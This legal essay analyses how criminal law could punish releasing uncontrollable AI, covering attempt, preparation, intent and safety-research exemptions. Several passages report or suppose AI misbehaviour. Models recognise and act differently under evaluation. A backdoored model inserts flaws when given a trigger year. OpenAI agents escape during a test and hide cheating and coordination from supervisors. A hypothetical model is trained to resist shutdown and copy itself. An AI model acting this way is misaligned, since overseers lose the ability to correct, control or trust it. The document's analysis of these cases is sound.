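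The proof concerns a single procedure that would work for all programs, but a court has to judge only one system. Engineers often prove that a particular program will finish or stay within certain limits, and a developer can refuse to run anything that the available checks cannot classify. The proof also applies to harmless programs such as spreadsheets, so it is not evidence that a given system is dangerous. A prosecutor could not use it to show that Astra was uncontrollable, and OpenAI could not use it as an excuse. It would matter only if a statute required a method that guaranteed the safety of every possible system, because nobody could comply.

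Testing also has practical limits. If a model obeys 300 shutdown commands out of 300, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it would disobey fewer than about 1 in 100. A system that receives millions of commands could still disobey tens of thousands of them. A single refusal is also weak evidence that a model is uncontrollable, because the operator may still be able to cut its power.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) examined how well models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that models can recognise many tests,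 but it doesn't show that they misbehave whenever they think nobody is testing them. Even so, a defendant's clean test results would be less persuasive, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. A prosecutor's alarming results would be less persuasive too, because the model may have been playing along with the scenario.

Anthropic's risk report shows how uncertain the experts are. The company claimed that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR reviewed the claim in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was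 not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

Both sides could call METR as a witness. The prosecutor would stress that nobody could rule out misalignment, and the defence that METR still thought the risk was low. If the prosecutor has to prove that the system was uncontrollable, this evidence should lead to an acquittal. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) describes OpenAI's announcement in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in one of its models. The announcement raises the same problem, because being unable to rule out a danger is a good reason for a company to be careful but a poor basis for sending someone to prison.

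The result changes if the crime is releasing a system *without having shown* that people can control it. The prosecutor would then have to prove only that the required evidence was missing, and the METR review might be enough to prove that. Such an offense resembles Magata's duty to build in safety. It would also make developers, rather than the public, bear the consequences of scientific uncertainty, which seems right when the risk is catastrophic but could prevent the release of many harmless systems.

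### Letting a regulator designate systems

A legislature could avoid asking juries to decide whether a system is uncontrollable. A regulator would designate particular systems as too dangerous to release, and releasing one of them would be a crime. The prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant released a designated system and knew it was designated.

American terrorism law already lets an official decide what a criminal ban covers. The Secretary of State designates foreign terrorist organisations, and anyone who knowingly gives one material support commits a crime. The organisation can challenge its designation in a federal appeals court, but a defendant charged with supporting it cannot contest the designation at trial. Drug law has a faster version, because chemists can often evade a ban by slightly altering a molecule. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld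 a law that lets the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs, because Congress had set limits on when the power applied.

A regulator could also apply standards that would be far too vague for a criminal charge. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a bill, includes a test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Officials can make that judgement, publish their reasons and defend them in court, but a developer could not reliably predict how a jury would decide the same question.

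Designation would greatly reduce the problem of fair warning, but the regulator would have to define what it had designated. Changing a single weight produces a different model, so the order would have to cover modified versions. American smallpox law covers modified viruses by setting a percentage of genes they must share with the original. AI has no obvious equivalent, and a new model trained on the answers of a banned one might behave much like it without containing any of its weights.

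The regulator would also need the power to act on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction, because METR's experience suggests that certainty will be rare. A government could misuse that power against a company it dislikes. A quick appeal to an independent court would help prevent this, provided that the ban stayed in force during the appeal.

The greatest weakness is that a regulator can only designate a system it knows about. OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing in July, and an outside official would probably have been slower. Legislators could reduce this problem by adding a compute threshold, above which developers would have to notify the regulator before training and wait for a decision before any release. Without the waiting period, a company could publish a model's weights, and thousands of people could copy them, before the regulator designated the model.

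## Which acts should be punished, and how early?

A duty to notify a regulator before training would apply long before any release. Legislators could criminalize conduct even earlier, such as buying the chips, or much later, such as an operator ignoring an order to switch a system off. Criminalizing earlier conduct is more likely to prevent a disaster, but it also covers more people who would never have caused one.

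### From an idea to a failure to shut down

| Act | Whom a crime at this point would catch | Lawful work it would also catch |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an idea | Someone who explains how to make a system resist shutdown, so that others can build one | Academic papers, including those that warn of the danger |
| Buying chips | A group equipping a secret laboratory | Universities, film studios and weather forecasters |
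| Funding | An investor who knowingly pays for a banned project | Pension funds with shares in technology companies |
| Training | A developer who builds a dangerous system, even if it never gets out | Large models for translation or drug design, if the test is computing power |
| Possessing weights | Someone who steals or keeps a banned model | Safety researchers, and cloud companies that store customers' files |
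| Internal use | A company whose agents escape before launch | The tests that show whether a model is safe |
| Public deployment | A company that sells access to a system it cannot control | Useful products that turn out to be harmless |
| Publishing weights | Someone who hands out copies that nobody can recall | Open-source developers, whose models outsiders study and improve |
| Failing to shut down | An operator who leaves a runaway system on | An operator who hesitates because the system also runs a hospital |

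Nearly everyone who publishes AI research, buys chips or invests in AI companies has ordinary reasons, and the act alone does not show who the exceptions are. A crime that covered these acts would therefore need a demanding mental element, such as an investor's knowledge that the money will pay for a banned system. Training is the first act that creates a dangerous system, so it is the earliest point at which a prosecutor could rely mainly on what a developer did rather than on what the developer was thinking.

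S. 5493, the Sanders and Casar bill, would ban possessing systems with a precursor trait. Britain already has a law against possessing certain models, though it did not take effect on Royal Assent. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a program "made or adapted" for creating sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Offenders had been retraining ordinary image models on pictures of abuse and selling the retrained models, which were legal even though the images were not.

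The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who optimise a model for abuse. A ban on uncontrollable AGI could not rely on that distinction, since hardly anyone adapts a model to make it uncontrollable. But legislators could copy some of the Act's defences. A person who receives an unsolicited illegal model has a defence if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time. An internet company that stores a user's files is not liable if it did not know about the model and removes it promptly once it does. Without such defences, a server's owner could become a criminal because an escaped AI copied itself onto their server.

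The last act in the table, failing to shut down an uncontrollable system, is hard to punish. Criminal law normally punishes a failure to act only if the person was able to act, and the operators of a truly uncontrollable system can't shut it down. The crime would therefore mostly apply in the short period when they still could. Legislators could make it more useful by requiring operators to try to cut the power at the first sign of trouble and to report the problem, even if the attempt fails.

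### Waiting for harm, proving danger or presuming it

A result offence, which applies only once an act has caused harm, would add little to the reasons developers already have to be careful, because a permanent loss of control might leave no court to try anyone. Developers who expected a catastrophe would have a much stronger reason than prison to stop, and those who thought the danger was tiny would not be afraid of a catastrophe or a trial.

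Legislators who want to punish an act before it causes harm can require the prosecutor to prove a danger in each case, or they can presume that the act is dangerous. German law on drink-driving does both. Under Section 315c of the Criminal Code, an unfit driver who endangers somebody's life, health or valuable property faces up to five years in prison. The courts normally look for a near miss, in which only luck prevented an accident. Under Section 316, driving while unfit is a crime even on an empty road, but the maximum sentence is one year.

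In an AI case of the first kind, the prosecutor might show that a model had copied half its weights to an outside computer when an engineer happened to cut the connection. This approach is fair to developers because it punishes only those who came close to disaster. But the next such incident might end in disaster, and many near misses would leave no clear evidence.

Robinson's *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* also criticises American offences of creating risk that are based on the Model Penal Code, because they define when someone's disregard of a risk is bad enough to punish but typically do not define which risks are forbidden. A developer could read such a statute and still not know whether a particular experiment was legal.

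If the law presumes danger, it can define the forbidden act exactly, such as training above a compute threshold without permission, but some people will be guilty even though their systems were harmless. The German combination would suit AI well, with a modest penalty for ignoring the rule and a much heavier one if the prosecutor can also prove that harm nearly occurred.

### Where an attempt begins

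Someone who tries to commit a crime and fails is usually guilty of an attempt, but lawyers disagree about when trying begins. In England and Wales, the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* requires a person to intend to commit the offence and to do something "more than merely preparatory" to it. The courts have sometimes applied this test strictly. In *Geddes* (1996), a teacher found a man who had no right to be on school premises in the school's lavatories. A rucksack he left nearby contained a large knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had never approached a pupil.

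The American test requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, and the step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose (full text in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*). The Code's examples include searching for the intended victim, unlawfully entering the building where the crime is to happen, and possessing equipment there that serves no lawful purpose. An American jury could therefore have convicted Geddes. According to an American treatise, in *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, the Code's test focuses on what the defendant has already done, whereas the older common law focused on what remained to be done.

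A person can be guilty of an attempt under either test even if the crime was impossible. Suppose someone steals a model and uploads it to the internet because he believes nobody will be able to control it, but the model turns out to be harmless. The prosecutor could charge the thief with an attempt and would need to prove only what he believed. This avoids the hardest problem in prosecuting the completed crime, proving that a system was uncontrollable.

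### Preparing for terrorism and mass killing

British terrorism law applies much earlier. Section 5 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it a crime to engage in "any conduct in preparation" for acts of terrorism, with the intention of committing them or helping someone else to. The maximum sentence is life in prison. According to the Act's official notes, attempt and conspiracy both require a specific offence, whereas for Section 5 a general intention to commit terrorism is enough. A person with that intention can be guilty just for possessing something that might be useful later.

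Terrorism normally requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. After the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024, Jonathan Hall (2025), the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, found that this left a gap. Two people who agree to carry out a massacre are guilty of conspiracy, but a person acting alone without such a cause can write careful plans for one without committing a crime. Hall recommended a new offence of doing anything in preparation for killing two or more people, with a maximum sentence of life. In *The Southport Inquiry*, a statement to Parliament in April 2026, the home secretary, Mahmood, promised to legislate as soon as there was parliamentary time.

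Hall's offence would cover a loner who built an AI system to kill people, but not one who released a system hoping it would be kind. The second loner might have an ideological cause, but Section 5 would normally apply only if the release was also meant to influence a government or intimidate the public. Parliament would need a separate provision, like the third paragraph of Mamak's draft, to punish preparations for a deliberate release.

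### One training run under each test

Suppose a country makes it a crime to intentionally release an AI system that humans cannot control, and also punishes any preparation for this crime, in the style of Section 5. A programmer who thinks AI should be free of human restrictions spends six months preparing to release such a system. The table shows when the programmer would probably become guilty, assuming the police can prove intent throughout.

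| Step | Preparation | Attempt, Model Penal Code | Attempt, English law |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: writes a plan to train a model and set it free | Yes | No | No |
| February: rents chips | Yes | Probably not | No |
| March: starts training a general model | Yes | Possibly | No |
| May: trains the model to resist shutdown and copy itself | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| 1 July: rents servers for the copies and writes a script to open the firewall | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
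| 2 July: runs the script, but a colleague pulls the plug | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The American test is met some weeks before the English one because a model trained to copy itself is strong evidence of the programmer's intent, while rented chips are not strong evidence because they have many lawful uses. Under the English test, the police might have to wait until the last day or two before the release, which is dangerous if the model can escape before the programmer is ready.

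Every answer in the table depends on intention. If a company took the same steps to study the model behind a firewall it trusted, every answer would be "no". This is the gap Magata found in preparatory offences. To cover AI companies, a law therefore needs an offence that is complete when the company breaks a rule, for example by starting a large training run without permission.

The answers also depend on what the main crime is. Sanders and Casar would ban developing a superintelligence as well as deploying one. If developing is the crime, then someone who means to build a superintelligence has arguably gone beyond preparation once training starts in March. ControlAI's draft also covers facilitating development, so a person could be guilty of attempting to facilitate it. When legislators criminalise conduct at an early stage, the general law of attempt can extend the offence to what came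 before, perhaps further back than they intended.

### The case against punishing early

Critics of preventive criminal law accept that the state may stop people who are about to do harm, but they worry about punishing somebody for harm that "has not yet occurred and may never do so", as Lucia Zedner puts it in *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*. Zedner and Andrew Ashworth, both Oxford law professors, led a research project on the subject. UKRI's summary of the project, *Preventive Justice*, describes a "remarkable proliferation" of preventive measures and calls for principled limits on them.

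The American philosopher Douglas Husak proposes five such limits in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), which discusses crimes that a person can commit without harming anyone. One is that a legislature may create such a crime only if deliberately causing the harm it is meant to prevent would itself rightly be a crime. Killing everyone obviously meets this condition, but letting machines run society does not clearly meet it, because voters might lawfully choose to do so. Magata's offences, which are meant to protect human autonomy, would therefore need to define the loss of autonomy more carefully.

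Husak also requires that the conduct make the harm more likely. Common sense is enough to show this for attempts, because people who try to do something often succeed. But when the accused has no harmful purpose, showing it requires evidence. Some evidence supports a compute threshold, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, though capability is not the same as loss of control.

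Even a real increase in risk does not justify punishment if the conduct is too remote from the harm. Husak's example is a person who orders a disguise for a robbery. The order makes the robbery more likely, but the person still has to get the disguise, go to the bank and commit the robbery. Buying chips is at least as remote from a loss of control. Husak would also require a high degree of culpability. Selling a gun makes a shooting more likely, but that alone does not justify punishing the seller, and the same applies to a chip dealer.

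Husak's last condition is that people should normally be able to escape liability by giving up in time. Ashworth and Zedner also emphasise that people are responsible agents who can still decide not to commit a crime. If the programmer in the example is already guilty in January, he or she loses that chance and also has less reason to stop, because a person already facing a long sentence has less to lose by carrying on.

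Punishing people at an early stage also gives officials a great deal of power. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation supports a new preparatory offence but warns that such offences depend on police, prosecutors and juries not making "terrible mistakes" about a person's true intentions. Duff, in *A Criminal Law for Citizens*, criticises the growing range of "ancillary" offences, such as failing to give the police information about terrorism. Magata's reporting duty and ControlAI's offences of obstructing inspectors are of this type. *Democratic limits to preventive criminal law* argues that crimes of pure preparation and possession undermine citizens' political independence from their government, on which democracy depends.

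Replacing crimes that cover early acts with official orders may not solve the problem. In Tzannetaki and Billis (2020), *Interview with Professors Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner*, Ashworth estimates that English law has about 25 kinds of preventive order. A civil court can typically impose one without the protections of a criminal trial, but breaking it is a crime that may carry up to five years in prison. A regulator's order to stop training an AI model would work similarly. A company would have lawyers to challenge the order, but a lone researcher might not, so there is a strong case for a quick and affordable appeal.

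### Replies to the critics

A *Book review* of Ashworth and Zedner's *Preventive Justice* (2014) notes that English law has long punished attempts and possession, though it agrees that the trend toward such preventive crimes has intensified. Sorell, in *The Scope of Serious Crime and Preventive Justice*, defends punishing preparation for the gravest crimes, such as terrorist mass killing, but objects to using similar measures against much less serious ones. A deliberate release of uncontrollable AGI would belong with the gravest crimes. Sorell's argument gives less support for punishing careless companies, because they are not preparing to commit a crime.

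A better reply is that a developer may have no later chance to change their mind. Husak's robber has to make several more decisions before anybody gets hurt, but a dangerous system, once trained, could escape without any further decision by its developer. It makes little sense to wait for people's next choice once they have created a danger that can develop without them. This reply justifies a crime at training or internal use, but not at the purchase of chips, which are harmless until somebody uses them.

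Licensing is also a practical answer to the objection about ordinary work, because developers would know in advance which large training runs are legal. But they would have to wait for a licence, and most of the people delayed would not be dangerous.

### Papers, code and weights

A law that makes publishing a crime has to respect freedom of speech. In the United States, the First Amendment protects scientific papers, and since the 1990s several courts have decided how far it protects computer code.

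Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The government treated encryption as a weapon and told him he needed an export licence. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that his source code, the version of a program that people can read, was protected speech. The court objected that licensing officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no effective review by a judge. The ruling is not a binding precedent because the court later withdrew it so that it could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

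Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on a website for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code also makes computers do things, the court gave the government more room to regulate code than to regulate essays. In a 2001 case about a program for copying DVDs, a third appeals court accepted that the program was speech but still upheld an order to remove it from a website.

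Weights probably have a weaker claim to protection than source code, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. But researchers study weights to find out how models work, and a court might take this into account. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous systems would have a reasonable chance of surviving in court if it were narrow and aimed at what the systems can do. If it worked by requiring a licence, Bernstein's case suggests that the regulator would need clear criteria, a deadline and court supervision.

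A law against publishing dangerous *ideas* would be much harder to defend. The US government came closest to such a ban in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used unclassified sources and interviews, but under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even a private citizen. A federal judge temporarily banned the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear annihilation, which would end everyone's rights.

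The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published the article. No higher court decided whether the judge was right. A government might use the same argument about annihilation against a paper on AI, but it would have to explain why that paper was as dangerous as the design of a bomb. The case also shows that a ban achieves little once several people can work out the same idea. Publishing weights is different, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch.

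Other countries protect research more directly. The German constitution guarantees freedom of science, and parliament may restrict it only to protect other constitutional values, such as human life. Magata's concern about proportionality would matter a great deal in Germany.

### Exempting safety research

Researchers sometimes have to build the thing a law prohibits. In 2024, a team led by Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The team then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove this hidden behaviour, and the training often failed to do so. Deceiving humans is one of the six precursor traits in the American bill, so without an exemption such an experiment could be a crime.

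The British law on abuse images had the same problem. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies could not safely test whether their AI models would produce illegal images, because producing one for a test might itself be a crime. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards had failed. The government proposed a power to create a defence for testers authorised by a minister.

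An exemption for AGI research should depend on authorisation too, because almost every developer could use a defence based only on good intentions. Every leading company does some safety research, and the OpenAI agents that escaped in July were taking part in a test. The regulator could authorise particular experiments on condition that the researchers isolate the system, limit its computing power, delete it afterwards and report any escape. The procedure would need to be simple enough for small university groups, because otherwise only the large companies that make these systems would be able to study their dangers.

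### A defence of voluntary withdrawal

Under the Model Penal Code, a person who has attempted a crime can avoid conviction by abandoning the effort or preventing the crime, if the change of heart is complete and voluntary. According to Open Casebook's text, this defence does not cover people who stop because they have become more likely to get caught or who are merely waiting for a better moment. The English statute on attempts contains no such defence. If the programmer in the example ran the script in London and then personally shut it down, a judge could consider this only at sentencing.

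An AI law should be more generous than either rule. Deleting a dangerous model makes the public safer even if the developer does it only because an inspector is coming. Under the American rule, that developer would have no defence, and so would have a reason to hide the model instead. A better rule would protect anyone who stops, secures or destroys every copy and tells the regulator before the system gets out, whatever their motive.

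The defence would also have to cover companies that never had a criminal purpose to renounce. A company that discovers a banned trait during training should be able to report it and stop without admitting to a crime punishable by 20 years in prison. The regulator would need to check that the company had deleted every copy of the weights, which is difficult because copies are easy to hide. The defence could not apply once a company had published the weights, because it could not delete other people's copies.

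## What must the developer have known or intended?

Few developers want to lose control of their AI, so a law also has to deal with those who expect or risk it. Suppose three people each publish the weights of the same model, and nobody can control it afterwards. An activist publishes it because she thinks AI should be free of human restrictions. The founder of a bankrupt start-up sells copies online to pay the company's debts, practically certain that no buyer will be able to control them. A chief executive sees some risk of losing control but goes ahead, expecting the model to do a great deal of good.

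### The activist and the founder

Under the *Model Penal Code*, the activist acts purposely. If a crime depends on an existing fact, such as a model being uncontrollable, the person need only believe or hope that the fact exists. The activist therefore cannot escape conviction by saying that nobody could be sure the model was uncontrollable. A low chance of success is no excuse either. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is unlikely. If the bullet kills the target, the assassin still intended the killing.

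A good motive does not negate intent. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing it. A researcher who released an uncontrollable AI to prove how dangerous such systems are would be in the same position.

The purpose can also be conditional. If the activist writes a script that will publish the weights only when the company tries to delete the model, the purpose is still criminal under the Code. The exception is a condition that removes the harm the law is meant to prevent, so a company that plans to release a model only if people can control it does not have a criminal purpose.

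The founder wants money, not an uncontrollable AI. Ashton quotes an example from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, in which a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. An English jury may find that he intended their deaths. An American lawyer would say he killed them knowingly, and a German lawyer would say he had direct intent. The founder would probably be guilty of a serious crime in all three countries.

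### The Berlin street race

The chief executive is harder to classify. An American court would ask whether the executive was reckless. As Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf explain in *Developments in German Criminal Law*, German law has no category of recklessness, so a German court would have to choose between conditional intent and conscious negligence.

The mental state that the offence requires can greatly affect the sentence. In February 2016, two men raced cars through the centre of Berlin at night. One of them drove through a red light at 160 to 170 km/h, where the limit was 50, and killed the driver of a crossing car. Negligent killing carried at most five years in prison, while murder carried a mandatory life sentence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld his conviction for murder in *Zur Bedeutung der Eigengefährdung für das Vorliegen von bedingtem Tötungsvorsatz* (2020).

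According to the court, a person has conditional intent to kill if they recognise death as a possible and not entirely remote result of what they do, and at least resign themselves to it for the sake of their goal, even if they regret it. A consciously negligent person also sees the possibility, but trusts seriously, and not just vaguely, that nobody will die. The danger of the act is important evidence but not decisive, so judges must also consider the person's character, motives and state of mind.

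A driver who knowingly risks their own life may well be trusting that nothing will go wrong. This argument did not help the Berlin driver, who felt safe in a modern car and expected only minor injuries. It would help the chief executive more, because human extinction would kill the executive too. But the BGH considers only the kind of accident that actually happened. A driver might accept the risk of hitting a pedestrian while trusting that there will be no collision with a lorry. The executive might trust that the AI will not kill everyone, yet accept that it may spread to other computers and never be recaptured. If the crime is releasing an uncontrollable system, accepting the risk of permanent escape would be enough.

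The driver also believed that he could always brake or swerve in time. The court gave this belief little weight because he could not see into the side street and knew he would be unable to react to a crossing car. He had knowingly given up control over what happened. A company does much the same when it publishes a model's weights, because it cannot recall them. An executive who keeps the model on the company's own servers has better reason to trust an emergency shutdown.

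The intent must also exist at the time of the act. The court had overturned an earlier murder verdict in 2018 because, on the trial court's findings, the drivers accepted the possibility of a death only when it was too late to brake. An executive who first recognises the danger an hour after publishing the weights has not intentionally released an uncontrollable system, but may have been negligent.

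One objection to the 2020 judgment is that accepting a *risk* of death is different from accepting a death, because every consciously negligent driver accepts some risk. Davaanyam and colleagues also report the argument that if such racing shows an intent to kill, the police should treat similar races as attempted murder even when nobody gets hurt. A Berlin court later convicted the second driver, whose car had not hit the victim's, of attempted murder.

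The same reasoning could apply even if the AI turns out to be harmless. An executive who had accepted a loss of control could be guilty of attempting the crime in Germany, though probably not in the United States.

Germany's parliament has since made the question less important for street racing. Under a 2017 law, a racer who intentionally endangers somebody and causes a death faces up to ten years in prison, even if the court does not find that the racer accepted the death. A civil-law country could similarly set a heavy penalty for knowingly creating a danger that people will lose control of the AI. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the executive had accepted the loss of control.

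### A chief executive who puts the risk at 10 per cent

Suppose the chief executive once told an interviewer that AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and now approves the release of a new model. Does the approval show intent, recklessness or neither?

The answer depends on what the 10 per cent refers to. Executives who give such figures are usually talking about all AI companies over many years. Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who supports the American bill, went further, telling Cappelletti that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. But he was making a forecast about the technology rather than an admission about a particular product. If the company's safety team had good evidence that the risk from this release was one in a million, the executive would probably not have intended the harm or been reckless about it.

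Now suppose the safety team estimates a 10 per cent chance that nobody will be able to control *this* model, and the executive reads its report before approving the release. The executive is reckless unless something justifies the risk. The Code does not set a percentage for a substantial risk, but 10 per cent is surely enough, since most people would think a one-in-ten chance of killing a single stranger very high. The executive does not act with purpose, because they do not want to lose control, or with knowledge, because one chance in ten is far too low.

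The German verdict would depend on the executive's attitude:

| The chief executive's state of mind | American verdict | German verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a general 10 per cent forecast, but has good evidence that this model is safe | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Knows of a 10 per cent risk from this model, but seriously trusts the safeguards to work | Reckless, unless the risk is justified | Conscious negligence |
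| Knows of the same risk and thinks the release is worth it even if people lose control | Reckless, unless the risk is justified | Conditional intent |
| Is practically certain that nobody can control this model | Knowledge | Direct intent |

S. 5493 covers recklessness, so an American executive could go to prison in either of the middle cases. Under Mamak's draft, an executive who accepted the loss of control would be guilty of the same offence as the activist. That seems harsh, because the executive hoped to avoid the disaster that the activist wanted.

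### Could the benefits justify the risk?

A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten if the patients would probably die without it and have agreed to the risk. A developer's chief executive might similarly argue that a new model will speed up medical research and save millions of lives, but sincerely believing this would not normally be enough. The jury would compare the executive's conduct with that of a law-abiding person in the same situation to decide whether the risk was justified.

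The relevant benefit is that of releasing the model now instead of later. Suppose it would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, which is very optimistic. Waiting six months for more safety work would then cost 3 million lives. If a loss of control would kill all 8 billion people, the delay would save more lives than it cost as long as it reduced the risk by more than

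3 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.04 percentage points

Cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent would be more than enough to justify waiting. If waiting could not make the model any safer, the executive would have to justify the whole risk. A 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and the model would need more than 130 years to save that many people.

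The result changes if the catastrophe is smaller. A 10 per cent chance of a cyberattack that kills 10,000 people means 1,000 expected deaths, and a model that saved millions could easily outweigh that. The prosecutor would therefore have to show what kind of catastrophe the executive had in mind.

Courts would probably be stricter than these figures suggest, partly because the surgeon's patients agreed to the operation, while the public was not asked about the release. Under ControlAI's draft, the executive could not rely on the intended benefits at all. This simplifies the law, but it makes sense only if legislators are confident that no benefit could outweigh the danger.

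### Acting before a rival does

AI executives often say they would slow down if others did. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

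Fear of a rival would rarely be a defence by itself. Duress normally requires a threat of death or serious injury, and a competitor's product launch is not such a threat. Many American states also recognise a "choice of evils" defence, which lets people break the law to prevent a greater harm, as when a hiker breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. But the harm usually has to be imminent, with no lawful way to avoid it. The executive could have reported the rival to the authorities, and if the defence succeeded anyway, every company in the race could use it.

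A better argument is that the executive's model is safer than the rival's and releasing it would protect the public. The jury would count that protection as a benefit when deciding whether the risk was justified. But the executive would need evidence that the release would stop the rival or make the rival's model less harmful. If the rival releases its model anyway, the public faces both risks. If each model has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²).

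In Germany, the argument might even help the prosecution. The Berlin driver was losing the race in a less powerful car and knew he could win only by taking the greatest possible risk. The BGH accepted that he was so determined to win that he was indifferent to the consequences. An executive who wrote "we have to ship this before they do" would give prosecutors similar evidence. But an executive who wanted to protect people from a careless rival would have a much better motive than a driver who raced to feel superior, and the court would have to consider that.

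### Sincere mistakes

Under the Code, a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means that the person lacked the required mental state. If the crime requires knowledge that the model is uncontrollable, an executive who sincerely thinks people can control it is innocent, however foolish that belief is. If recklessness is enough, the mistake is a defence only if the executive was unaware of any substantial risk. Believing that the release will probably be fine is not a defence, because someone who believes this recognises that it might not be. In Germany, a person who makes a sincere mistake lacks intent but may still have been negligent.

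Before July, an executive might have honestly concluded from a model's good behaviour that it was under control. That month, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked. A jury would now be more sceptical of an executive who claimed to have made this mistake, at least if the executive had heard about the incident.

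A mistake may also reduce the grade of the crime instead of excusing it. Suppose an executive releases a model without a licence, wrongly believing that it is easy to control. Releasing even a controllable model without a licence would be an offence, so the Code would allow a conviction for the more serious crime, but only at the grade of the licensing offence. A developer who reasonably relied on an official permit that later turned out to be invalid would have a full defence, but would have to prove it.

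### Wilful blindness

An executive might try to avoid guilt by not finding out whether a system can be controlled. Courts call this wilful blindness and often treat it as knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court also required deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth.

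Suppose the safety team tells the chief executive that the model has failed most of its shutdown tests and that a full report will follow. The executive cancels the report and releases the model. A jury could well conclude that the executive knew the model was uncontrollable. But wilful blindness requires a high probability, so an executive who was told of a 10 per cent risk and refused to read more would only be reckless. An executive who never ordered any tests might not even be reckless, which is a good reason to create a separate duty to test.

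Whether a developer acted knowingly also depends on the statute's wording, because the Code requires only a high probability for a fact that already exists but practical certainty for a future result. The executive who cancelled the report could be guilty under a statute that prohibits knowingly releasing a system *that is uncontrollable*. But if the statute instead prohibits knowingly *causing a loss of control*, the executive might be acquitted, because failed tests do not make that loss practically certain.

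### Test results, safety reports and public statements

The Berlin driver had told a traffic psychologist that he avoided the risk of such accidents by day but took it at night. The BGH accepted this remark as evidence that he knew the danger. An AI company's emails and meeting notes could likewise be evidence that an executive knew the danger.

The best evidence would be the test results that the executive read before approving the release, and what the executive did about them. Overruling the safety team's objections without giving a reason would suggest conscious disregard of the risk. An executive who delayed the launch and ordered new tests could more easily prove that they seriously believed in the safeguards. A report the executive never saw would prove little about their state of mind, though it might show that the company was badly run.

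A published safety report can count for or against its developer. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" caused by their models if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company whose internal tests contradicted its published report might lose that protection, because the contradiction would suggest that it knew about the risk.

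Public warnings are weaker evidence. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that it is irresponsible to let AI leaders make their products more advanced if they "acknowledge they are losing control". That is a good argument for regulation, but a prosecutor has to prove what an executive knew about a particular model. If courts relied heavily on interviews, executives who warned the public would be easier to convict than those who kept quiet, and company lawyers would soon advise everyone to say nothing. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring some evidence of awareness specific to the model.

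### Which facts must the developer know?

A legislature might make it a crime when anyone "knowingly releases an uncontrollable AGI". Under the Code, a mental element stated once normally applies to every material part of the offence, so the prosecutor would have to prove the executive knew both that the model was being released and that it was uncontrollable. The executive who had read about the 10 per cent risk would therefore be acquitted.

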